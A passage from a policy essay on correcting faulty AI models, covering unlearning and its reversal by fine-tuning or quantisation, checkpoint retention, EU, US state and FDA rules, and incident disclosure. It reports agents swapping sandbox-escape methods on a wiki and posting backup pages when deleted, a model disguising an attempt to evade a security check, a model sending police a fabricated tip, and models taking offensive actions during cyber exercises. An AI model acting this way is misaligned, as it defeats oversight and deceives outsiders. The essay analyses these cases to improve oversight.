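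An unlearned model should have about the same loss on deleted text as a model retrained without it. If the retrained model would have a loss of 2.5 on someone's deleted biography, a loss of 9 in the unlearned model would be too high. The unlearned model would be assigning the biography an unusually low probability, which could reveal that the developer had tried to remove it.

### How much comes back

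Researchers often test unlearning on material they have added to a model themselves. TOFU, a 2024 benchmark, contains questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Since the authors don't exist, researchers can train one model on all of them and another on all except those to be forgotten, then check whether unlearning makes the first model behave like the second. The comparison is clean, but using added material may make unlearning look more durable than it is. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger found signs that facts learned during original training are harder to remove than facts added later by fine-tuning.

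Deeb and Roger's test, first published in 2024, checks whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model or only hides it. They applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the model on some of them, and then asked about the others, which could not be inferred from the first group. A model that had lost the information should have had to guess, but this one recovered 88% of its accuracy from before unlearning on facts learned in the original training.

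In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Zora Che and colleagues tried eight methods of removing knowledge about dangerous biology from Llama 3 8B. They used multiple-choice questions to measure what knowledge remained, and found that fine-tuning could undo the unlearning within 16 steps. Casper and colleagues' 2026 review suggests that this weakness has persisted.

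Removed knowledge can also return when nobody is trying to recover it. People routinely quantise models, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, to run them on cheaper hardware. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested how this affects models that had been made to forget news articles or Harry Potter books. With unlearning methods that also protected the model's other abilities, the models had 21% of the targeted knowledge on average before quantisation and 83% after quantisation to four bits per weight.

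Rounding explains much of this. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.62 to 0.65 and compression then rounds it to the nearest multiple of 0.2, both values become 0.6 and the correction disappears. Unlearning methods that protect the rest of the model tend to make small changes, which rounding can erase. A company that tests only its full-size model could therefore certify a deletion that fails in the compressed version its customers use.

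A more durable approach is to train a fresh or partly scrambled model to imitate the outputs of the unlearned one. The new model picks up the behaviour but much less of the hidden knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Bruce W. Lee and colleagues matched the durability of retraining on simple language and arithmetic tasks, using 60% to 80% of the computing power that retraining needs. That is still far too much computing for individual deletion requests.

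Most of these experiments tried to remove a subject, a book or a collection of articles. They are weaker evidence about a single person's address, which a model might have learned less firmly. But they do show that a model's failure to output information after unlearning is poor proof that the information has been erased.

### Filter, unlearn or retrain?

The times below are rough, and assume a large language model that the developer hosts itself.

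| | Output filter | Approximate unlearning | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours or days | Days or weeks | Months |
| What stays in the weights | Everything | An uncertain amount | Only what other sources taught the model |
| Best available proof | Tests of many phrasings | Attempts to recover the data, including after compression | Records of the training data and process |
| If the weights leak | No protection | Limited protection | The removed data stays out |

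Of the three methods, only a filter could protect someone like Holmen within a day. However, it has to store something about a person to recognise them. A company could store a hash of the name, but a hash won't match a misspelling or a description such as "the father from Trondheim".

The strongest practical response to a valid erasure request probably uses several methods in turn. The company can filter the model's answers immediately, remove the source from its dataset, and train the next model without it. The old model still contains the data, so this works only if the company sets a date to retire it. Setting a date does little for an open-weight model, since other people can keep their copies.

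### Keeping a copy of what must go

A developer that keeps old checkpoints can reverse a bad update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and investigators can use them to find out when a fault began. But a checkpoint saved before an erasure still contains everything the company was supposed to remove, so rolling back to it could put that data back into service months later.

Even perfect retraining doesn't fully protect people while the earlier weights remain available. In *Breaking the Gold Standard* (2025), Xiaoyu Wu and colleagues compared a model from before the deletion with one retrained without the data. Using both, they extracted more of the deleted data than they could from the old model alone, in some cases twice as much.

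Sealed retention is a possible compromise. The developer would encrypt the old checkpoint, keep it off its working servers and give part of the key to an independent party, such as a court-appointed custodian. Nobody could open the checkpoint without a recorded reason, and the custodian would destroy the key on a fixed date.

OpenAI has done something similar with conversations. In May 2025, during a copyright case brought by the New York Times, a US court ordered the company to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said it stored them separately under a legal hold, with access limited to a small, audited team. It had to preserve new chats until that September.

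Keeping encrypted weights can be legally difficult because the GDPR counts storage as processing. Encryption makes misuse less likely, but if the weights contain personal data, a company that can arrange to decrypt them still holds that data. The law allows companies to keep data they need for a legal obligation or claim. In some circumstances, a person can also ask for restriction instead of erasure, which generally lets the company store the data but not use it. A general wish to audit old models would be a much weaker justification for keeping the data.

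The Everalbum order has a similar limit. It let the company keep material it would otherwise have had to delete, but only if a government agency requested the material or the law required keeping it, for example as evidence in a lawsuit. The company had to describe what it was keeping and identify the specific obligation. Within 30 days after that obligation ended, it had to swear that it had destroyed the material. The order seems a good template for sealed retention during an investigation, and for noyb's request to limit processing while regulators consider the Holmen case, but it doesn't support keeping a forbidden model indefinitely in case it proves useful.

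A developer can keep some evidence without keeping the weights. A hash of the deleted checkpoint would let an investigator recognise an exact copy that surfaced later, and saved test results would show how the model behaved on those tests. Neither would allow new tests on the old model, so an investigator who needs to run them has to ask for a legal hold before the deletion date.

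## What rules require of a correction, and what they should require

The FTC's order against Everalbum listed what the company had to delete and gave a date for each item. The main AI laws in Europe and the United States are much vaguer about corrections. They can require a developer to fix a faulty system or report an incident, but they don't set a test the fix must pass. Rules for medical software and cars are more specific, and AI rules could borrow from them.

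### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest rules on corrections apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think such a system violates the Act must immediately make it comply, or withdraw, disable or recall it. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and report its corrective action to the authorities.

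Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died and two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. It can send an incomplete report first. Before informing the authorities, it may not alter the system during an investigation in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. An engineer who keeps rewriting a prompt to see what helps could break this rule without meaning to.

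Some changes also require a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before going on sale. These are "substantial modifications", meaning changes that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. The test is the effect of the change, so a new system prompt could qualify, and a small round of fine-tuning might not. For systems that keep learning after release, the Act exempts changes that the provider described in advance.

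The high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. A general chatbot is not usually high-risk, so these articles would probably not have covered GPT-4o's flattery even if they had been in force.

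The companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models already have separate duties. Article 55 requires them to document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and to report them without undue delay. The European Commission can ask a company to reduce a model's risks, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's life. The two GPT-4o versions from spring 2025 would therefore count as one model. A different company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is large enough, and the Commission suggests a threshold of a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold is a poor guide to risk, since Mendoza-Smith hid a second behaviour in a model for less than $10 of computing.

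### The code of practice

Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The safeguards it lists include filtering a model's inputs and outputs and training the model to refuse. Developers who sign the code promise that their safeguards will withstand attempts to defeat them. They also promise to update a model's safety report when its abilities change materially, whether through more training, new tools or more computing power during use.

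Signatories must send a first report of a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, or within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. They must send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The report must analyze the root cause and any safeguards that failed. These requirements are more demanding than the Act's, but the developer largely decides when the incident is resolved.

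### State laws and bills in Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of these incidents involve physical harm or a catastrophe, but one category requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's long-running model, which disguised an attempt to evade a security check, arguably deceived its developer in this way. It is much less clear that the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, because the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

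Under SB 53, a developer must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" model. Large developers explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a change is substantial. The frameworks must also describe how the developers judge whether their safeguards are adequate, but the law sets no minimum result.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law but shortens the usual reporting deadline to 72 hours.

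Congress has only proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

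Any rules for approving models must specify whether a corrected model counts as a new release. If retraining a model required a new approval but changing its prompt did not, developers would have a reason to keep patching faults that they ought to train out.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Separates runtime patches from weight changes? | Requires proof that a fix worked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed | No, the effect of the change decides | Only that the whole system complies |
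| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | No | No set test |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Lists both, with no separate rules | Robust safeguards, but no pass mark |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | No | No |
| The three bills in Congress | Not law | Not in the provisions above | Not in the provisions above |

These laws don't separate the two kinds of correction, which is mostly sensible. A prompt can do more harm than a weight edit, as Grok's old instructions did in July 2025. The bigger weakness is that the laws don't require proof that a correction works, so a company can meet its deadlines with one that barely does.

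### Medical software: agreeing the test in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to review significant changes to an approved medical device. This is awkward for AI devices, which manufacturers may want to retrain often. Since 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without seeking approval again.

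In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommends three parts for each plan:

1. A description of the specific changes the manufacturer expects to make.
2. A protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining, the tests, the results the new version must achieve and how it will reach users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together.

In an invented example, a program looks for signs of stroke on brain scans. The plan allows retraining on images from new scanners if the new version detects at least 92% of strokes and correctly clears at least 88% of healthy patients. A retrained version detects 95% of strokes but clears only 84% of healthy patients. The manufacturer can't release it under the plan, even though it is better at detecting strokes. The second condition prevents the manufacturer from accepting too many false alarms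 in exchange for a higher detection rate.

An AI company could write a similar plan for a misuse classifier, specifying which parts can change, how many harmful requests a new version must catch, and how many harmless ones it may flag. With such a plan, Anthropic and the US government would both have known in June what Fable 5's new classifier had to achieve.

A plan can cover only changes that someone foresaw. A company can expect to retrain a classifier, but OpenAI probably had no plan written for the goblin problem. A chatbot also has far more uses than a stroke detector, so two test results would be much weaker evidence of how it performs.

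### Car recalls: checking the remedy afterwards

US car makers must report a safety defect within five working days of determining that one exists. They must then notify owners, provide a free remedy and file quarterly reports on how many vehicles have received it. Over-the-air software updates count as remedies, so a recall no longer has to require a visit to a garage.

Tesla's recall of about two million cars in December 2023 was of this kind. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had been investigating crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and was concerned that its controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla's update made the alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers turned on automatic steering, and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

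In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. Updated cars had been in further crashes, and the agency's first tests of the remedy had raised concerns. NHTSA also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. The following month the agency told Tesla it knew of 20 crashes in cars with the update.

Twenty crashes don't prove that the update failed, because two million cars drive many miles and no update could prevent every crash. To judge the remedy, an investigator would need to compare crashes per mile with Autopilot on before and after the update. The inquiry is still a useful precedent because NHTSA had a record of which cars were covered, tested the remedy itself and could demand more data from Tesla. By contrast, Canada's privacy regulator had to judge Grok's new safeguards from documents.

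A high completion rate also does not mean that a remedy is effective, since every eligible car can receive an update that does too little. AI developers can install a correction in every copy of a model they host at once, so the main question for those models is whether the correction works.

### An early plan for AI incidents

Another approach comes from incident response in cybersecurity, which O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) adapted in *Deployment corrections* for dangerous AI models already in use. Their process has four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution, and recovery. They list five kinds of correction, ranging from blocking particular users or limiting how often people can use the model to shutting it down completely.

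This list mixes runtime patches with weight changes. Output filters and attempts to remove a dangerous ability by fine-tuning both appear under "capability or feature restrictions". But O'Brien and colleagues separate containment, which limits the immediate damage, from remediation, which fixes the root of the problem. If a user is designing a pathogen, disabling the account is containment, and changing the model so that it can't help the next user is remediation. They note that remediation may take time, and that developers may need to test extensively for new faults caused by the repair.

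They also consider who has the authority to act. In one of their invented scenarios, a model starts hijacking other users' requests during the night, and the security team works out what has happened by 5 a.m. The chief executive is asleep, but the response plan already allows the team's leader to shut the model down, and the leader does so. They compare this authority to the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker on the line can pull to stop production.

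The plan doesn't cover open-weight models, because its restrictions largely can't be enforced on them. It also gives better guidance on stopping a model than on showing that it is safe to restart. O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for bringing back a model that could cause a catastrophe, with outside auditors involved, but they don't define that bar. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeats the main recommendations and stresses that they need thresholds for action and continuous logging.

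### The wiki that nobody reported

OpenAI had adopted much of this by 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May of that year, has sections on detecting, investigating and externally reporting critical safety incidents. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* adds that automated monitoring, employees or users can raise an incident, and that response teams then assess its cause and contain the incident.

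That same month, OpenAI's agents began writing to a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 of their posts. The agents were working on timed research tasks and used the wiki to exchange answers and ways to escape their restricted environments. In June, a moderator noticed and began deleting the posts, and the agents put up backup pages. Visits from OpenAI's network first appeared on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day.

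OpenAI said nothing publicly until the researchers published their findings on 4 September, about 11 weeks later. It explained that it had treated misalignment largely as a research question, which it would normally write up in documents such as system cards. OpenAI had handled the July breach of Hugging Face through its security process instead, and disclosed it the next day. So an incident-response plan was available, but the wiki activity stayed out of public view because of how OpenAI classified it.

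The law might not have helped. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU code's deadlines apply to security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents doesn't clearly count as either.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the new reporting rules that OpenAI published on 16 September. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, take longer. The company may publish a notice before it has finished investigating, but legal or security obligations can delay the details. Employees who think a case should be public and are overruled can go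 to senior leadership.

The slow track is a weak point because it will often apply when outsiders have been affected, and those outsiders may have the most urgent need to know. It also has no fixed deadline in Fried and Sabin's account.

According to *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026), the first six reports all concerned unreleased models or training runs. They are useful early warnings, but they don't show how OpenAI will report a fault in a product that people pay for. In *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, OpenAI says it observed the behaviour within the previous six months. If that statement is accurate, more than four months passed before anyone noticed the earliest incident, which dates from October 2025.

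### A false tip about a murder

Anthropic's October 2026 disclosure shows even more clearly why slow detection matters. The company had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a made-up tip beginning "I may have information regarding this case". The police system marked the notification as spam, so no detective followed it up.

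Claude's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The simplest runtime patch would have been to add a sentence to the prompt banning them. Anthropic instead turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour. That was the better choice, because a ban on form submissions would not have covered the other incidents in the same report, in which models exploited flaws in outside servers.

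Most of the two-month delay that the police called unacceptable was a delay in detection, though The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) describes it as a delay in reporting. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip, finding it in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It published its report 11 days later, on 9 October.

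Eleven days would have met California's 15-day deadline if the law had covered a false tip. Those eleven days included nine business days, which is within the longer of OpenAI's two limits. All these deadlines start only after the company knows about the incident, so a company could meet them all and still leave the police uninformed for months.

Reading a sample of the logs would not have solved the problem, because staff who review 1% of test runs at random have a 1% chance of finding an incident that happened once. It would be better to automatically check every action that sends something to the outside world, such as a form, an upload or a post. Agents mostly read web pages, so most of their actions would not need checking, and the checks would have covered both the false tip and the wiki.

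### Nine steps for a correction

The cases suggest a sequence of steps for correcting most serious faults in a hosted model. The last column of the table shows whether each step is based on existing law, a published proposal or voluntary rule, or an inference from the cases.

| Step | A failure it answers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Contain the fault | Grok stayed online for hours after staff saw its antisemitic replies | EU law for high-risk systems, once it applies; O'Brien and colleagues for others |
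| 2. Preserve logs and versions | Outsiders have no dated copy of the GPT-4o version that OpenAI restored | Partly EU law; keeping every component is an inference |
| 3. Notify | Philadelphia police learned of the false tip more than two months late | Existing law for the gravest harms; OpenAI's voluntary rules for lesser ones |
| 4. Patch | xAI left two routes to Grok's image tool without the new block for six days | Published proposal; covering every route is an inference |
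| 5. Test on the incident and on unrelated tasks | A length limit made Claude Code worse at its work | Published proposal; required for medical devices with a change plan |
| 6. Find the cause | GPT-4o's leaked prompts pointed to the wrong one | EU law for high-risk systems, once it applies; the EU code for others |
| 7. Decide whether the weights must change | GPT-5.5 kept its goblin habit under a prompt that banned it | Inference |
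| 8. Set a review date | No published count shows whether Codex still needs the goblin rule | Inference |
| 9. Control removal | Drivers could easily reverse part of Tesla's remedy | Inference |

The order is flexible. Steps 1 and 2 should happen almost together, because containment can destroy evidence. Before replacing a prompt or rolling back a model, the developer should save everything listed in the version record described earlier, which can be done in minutes for a hosted model. Signatories to the EU code already commit to keeping their incident documentation for at least five years, though legal duties to delete personal data may limit what the logs can contain.

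Containment also needs someone with the authority to act, although an automatic control can be faster. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Companies should notify the people affected as well as the government. Car makers have to write to owners, whereas California's law only requires a report to the state. The wiki's moderator spent part of June deleting posts written by a company's agents and received no explanation from the company.

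### How to test for side effects

A developer can find out whether a patch works by replaying the incident with a proper baseline. Testing on unrelated tasks shows what else the patch has changed, but only if the rule requires the developer to show that performance on those tasks hasn't dropped. Developers often look for a statistically significant drop and ship the patch if they don't find one. A small test rarely finds one, so this practice rewards testing as little as possible.

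The alternative is to choose the largest acceptable drop in advance and require evidence that the true drop is smaller. Suppose that the limit is 2 percentage points, and a developer runs 2,000 tasks with and without the patch. The patched model fails 60 tasks that the old one solved and solves 40 that the old one failed, for a net loss of 20 tasks, or 1 point. The standard error of the difference is

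√(60 + 40 − (60 − 40)² / 2,000) / 2,000 ≈ 0.005

or half a point. Adding two standard errors to the measured loss gives a plausible worst case of 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2 points, so the patch only just passes.

With 200 tasks and the same proportions, the patched model would lose six and gain four. The measured loss would still be 1 point, but the standard error would be about 1.6 points and the worst case 4.2. The patch would fail, and the developer would have to run more tasks. Under the usual rule it would pass, since a loss of 1 point with a standard error of 1.6 isn't significant.

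The unrelated tasks should include harmless requests that resemble the forbidden ones. They should also include requests the model should refuse, because weight edits have weakened refusals. Setting the required results in advance, as the FDA does, also stops a developer from choosing a convenient limit after seeing the test results.

### From the cause to the weights

To find the cause of a fault, the developer should change the suspected cause and check whether the behaviour changes, not just locate a line or weight that makes the fault go away. Anthropic did this after Claude models took misaligned actions during cybersecurity exercises. One explanation was that the models thought they were in a simulation, so the company edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the situation was real, then let Claude Mythos 5 continue from there. The model still took offensive actions,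 even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. This counts against the idea that a clearer prompt would be enough, although it comes from a single transcript. Anthropic published the transcript so that other researchers could build on the analysis.

Once the cause is known, the developer can decide whether to change the weights. A patch may be enough if the fault is in the software around the model, as it was with Claude Code, or if the harm is trivial. A weight change makes more sense when the model keeps trying to do something dangerous, when users can reach the model without the patch, or when the patch blocks too many legitimate requests. If the developer leaves the weights alone, it should record why, because a patch meant to last a week can easily become permanent.

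A review date helps to prevent that. On that date, somebody should have to run the incident test with the patch turned off. If the fault has gone, they can remove the patch. If it returns, they should keep the patch and set another date. The patch shouldn't switch off automatically, since a forgotten filter is usually less dangerous than one that disappears on schedule. A condition can serve the same purpose as a review date. Anthropic's evaluations, for instance, stay offline until the company has confirmed that its monitoring works.

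Removing a correction needs the same test, and if the fault is dangerous, it should also need a second person's approval and an entry in the version record. For example, SpaceXAI stopped Grok Build's uploads with a server switch, and users currently have to trust the company not to reverse it.

### Costs, secrecy and urgent fixes

Requiring all nine steps before a patch goes live would do harm. When OpenAI changed GPT-4o's prompt, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, which means at least 71 million people used it on an average day. Waiting a day for a thorough test would have left users with the flattering model for another day.

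Developers should therefore release an urgent patch after a brief check and test it fully within a fixed period, perhaps a week. Changes that aren't urgent, such as Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code, can wait for the tests. Some developers would be tempted to call everything urgent, but less so if they had to log each emergency patch publicly and test it by the deadline.

Full testing and log storage are expensive. If every prompt edit triggered the whole sequence, developers would probably save up edits and release them in large batches, which would make faults harder to trace. Correcting a typing error in a prompt needs only an entry in the version record and a routine test. The full sequence is for faults that have caused harm or could plausibly cause serious harm. Rules could also place lighter reporting duties on small companies, as California does by reserving its heaviest duties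 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Disclosure can help attackers too, especially before the patch is in place. A public report can leave out jailbreaks and classifier thresholds and still give the date, the type of fault, the components changed, the number of tests and the results. Regulators and independent testers can see the rest in confidence. California already exempts incident reports from its public records law. O'Brien and colleagues suggest borrowing coordinated disclosure from cybersecurity, in which companies likely to have the same weakness hear about it privately and have time to fix it before the details are published. This secrecy should have an end date, or a company could use it to hide a failed correction.

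Reporting rules could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. If the deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, and the report brings bad publicity or a fine, a company that never checks its logs has nothing to report. Anthropic found the false tip by examining its own records and drew criticism that a developer that didn't check would have avoided. Regulators could counter this by requiring prompt automated checks of what agents send to outside systems, and by treating a failure to check more severely than a fault that the company found and reported itself.
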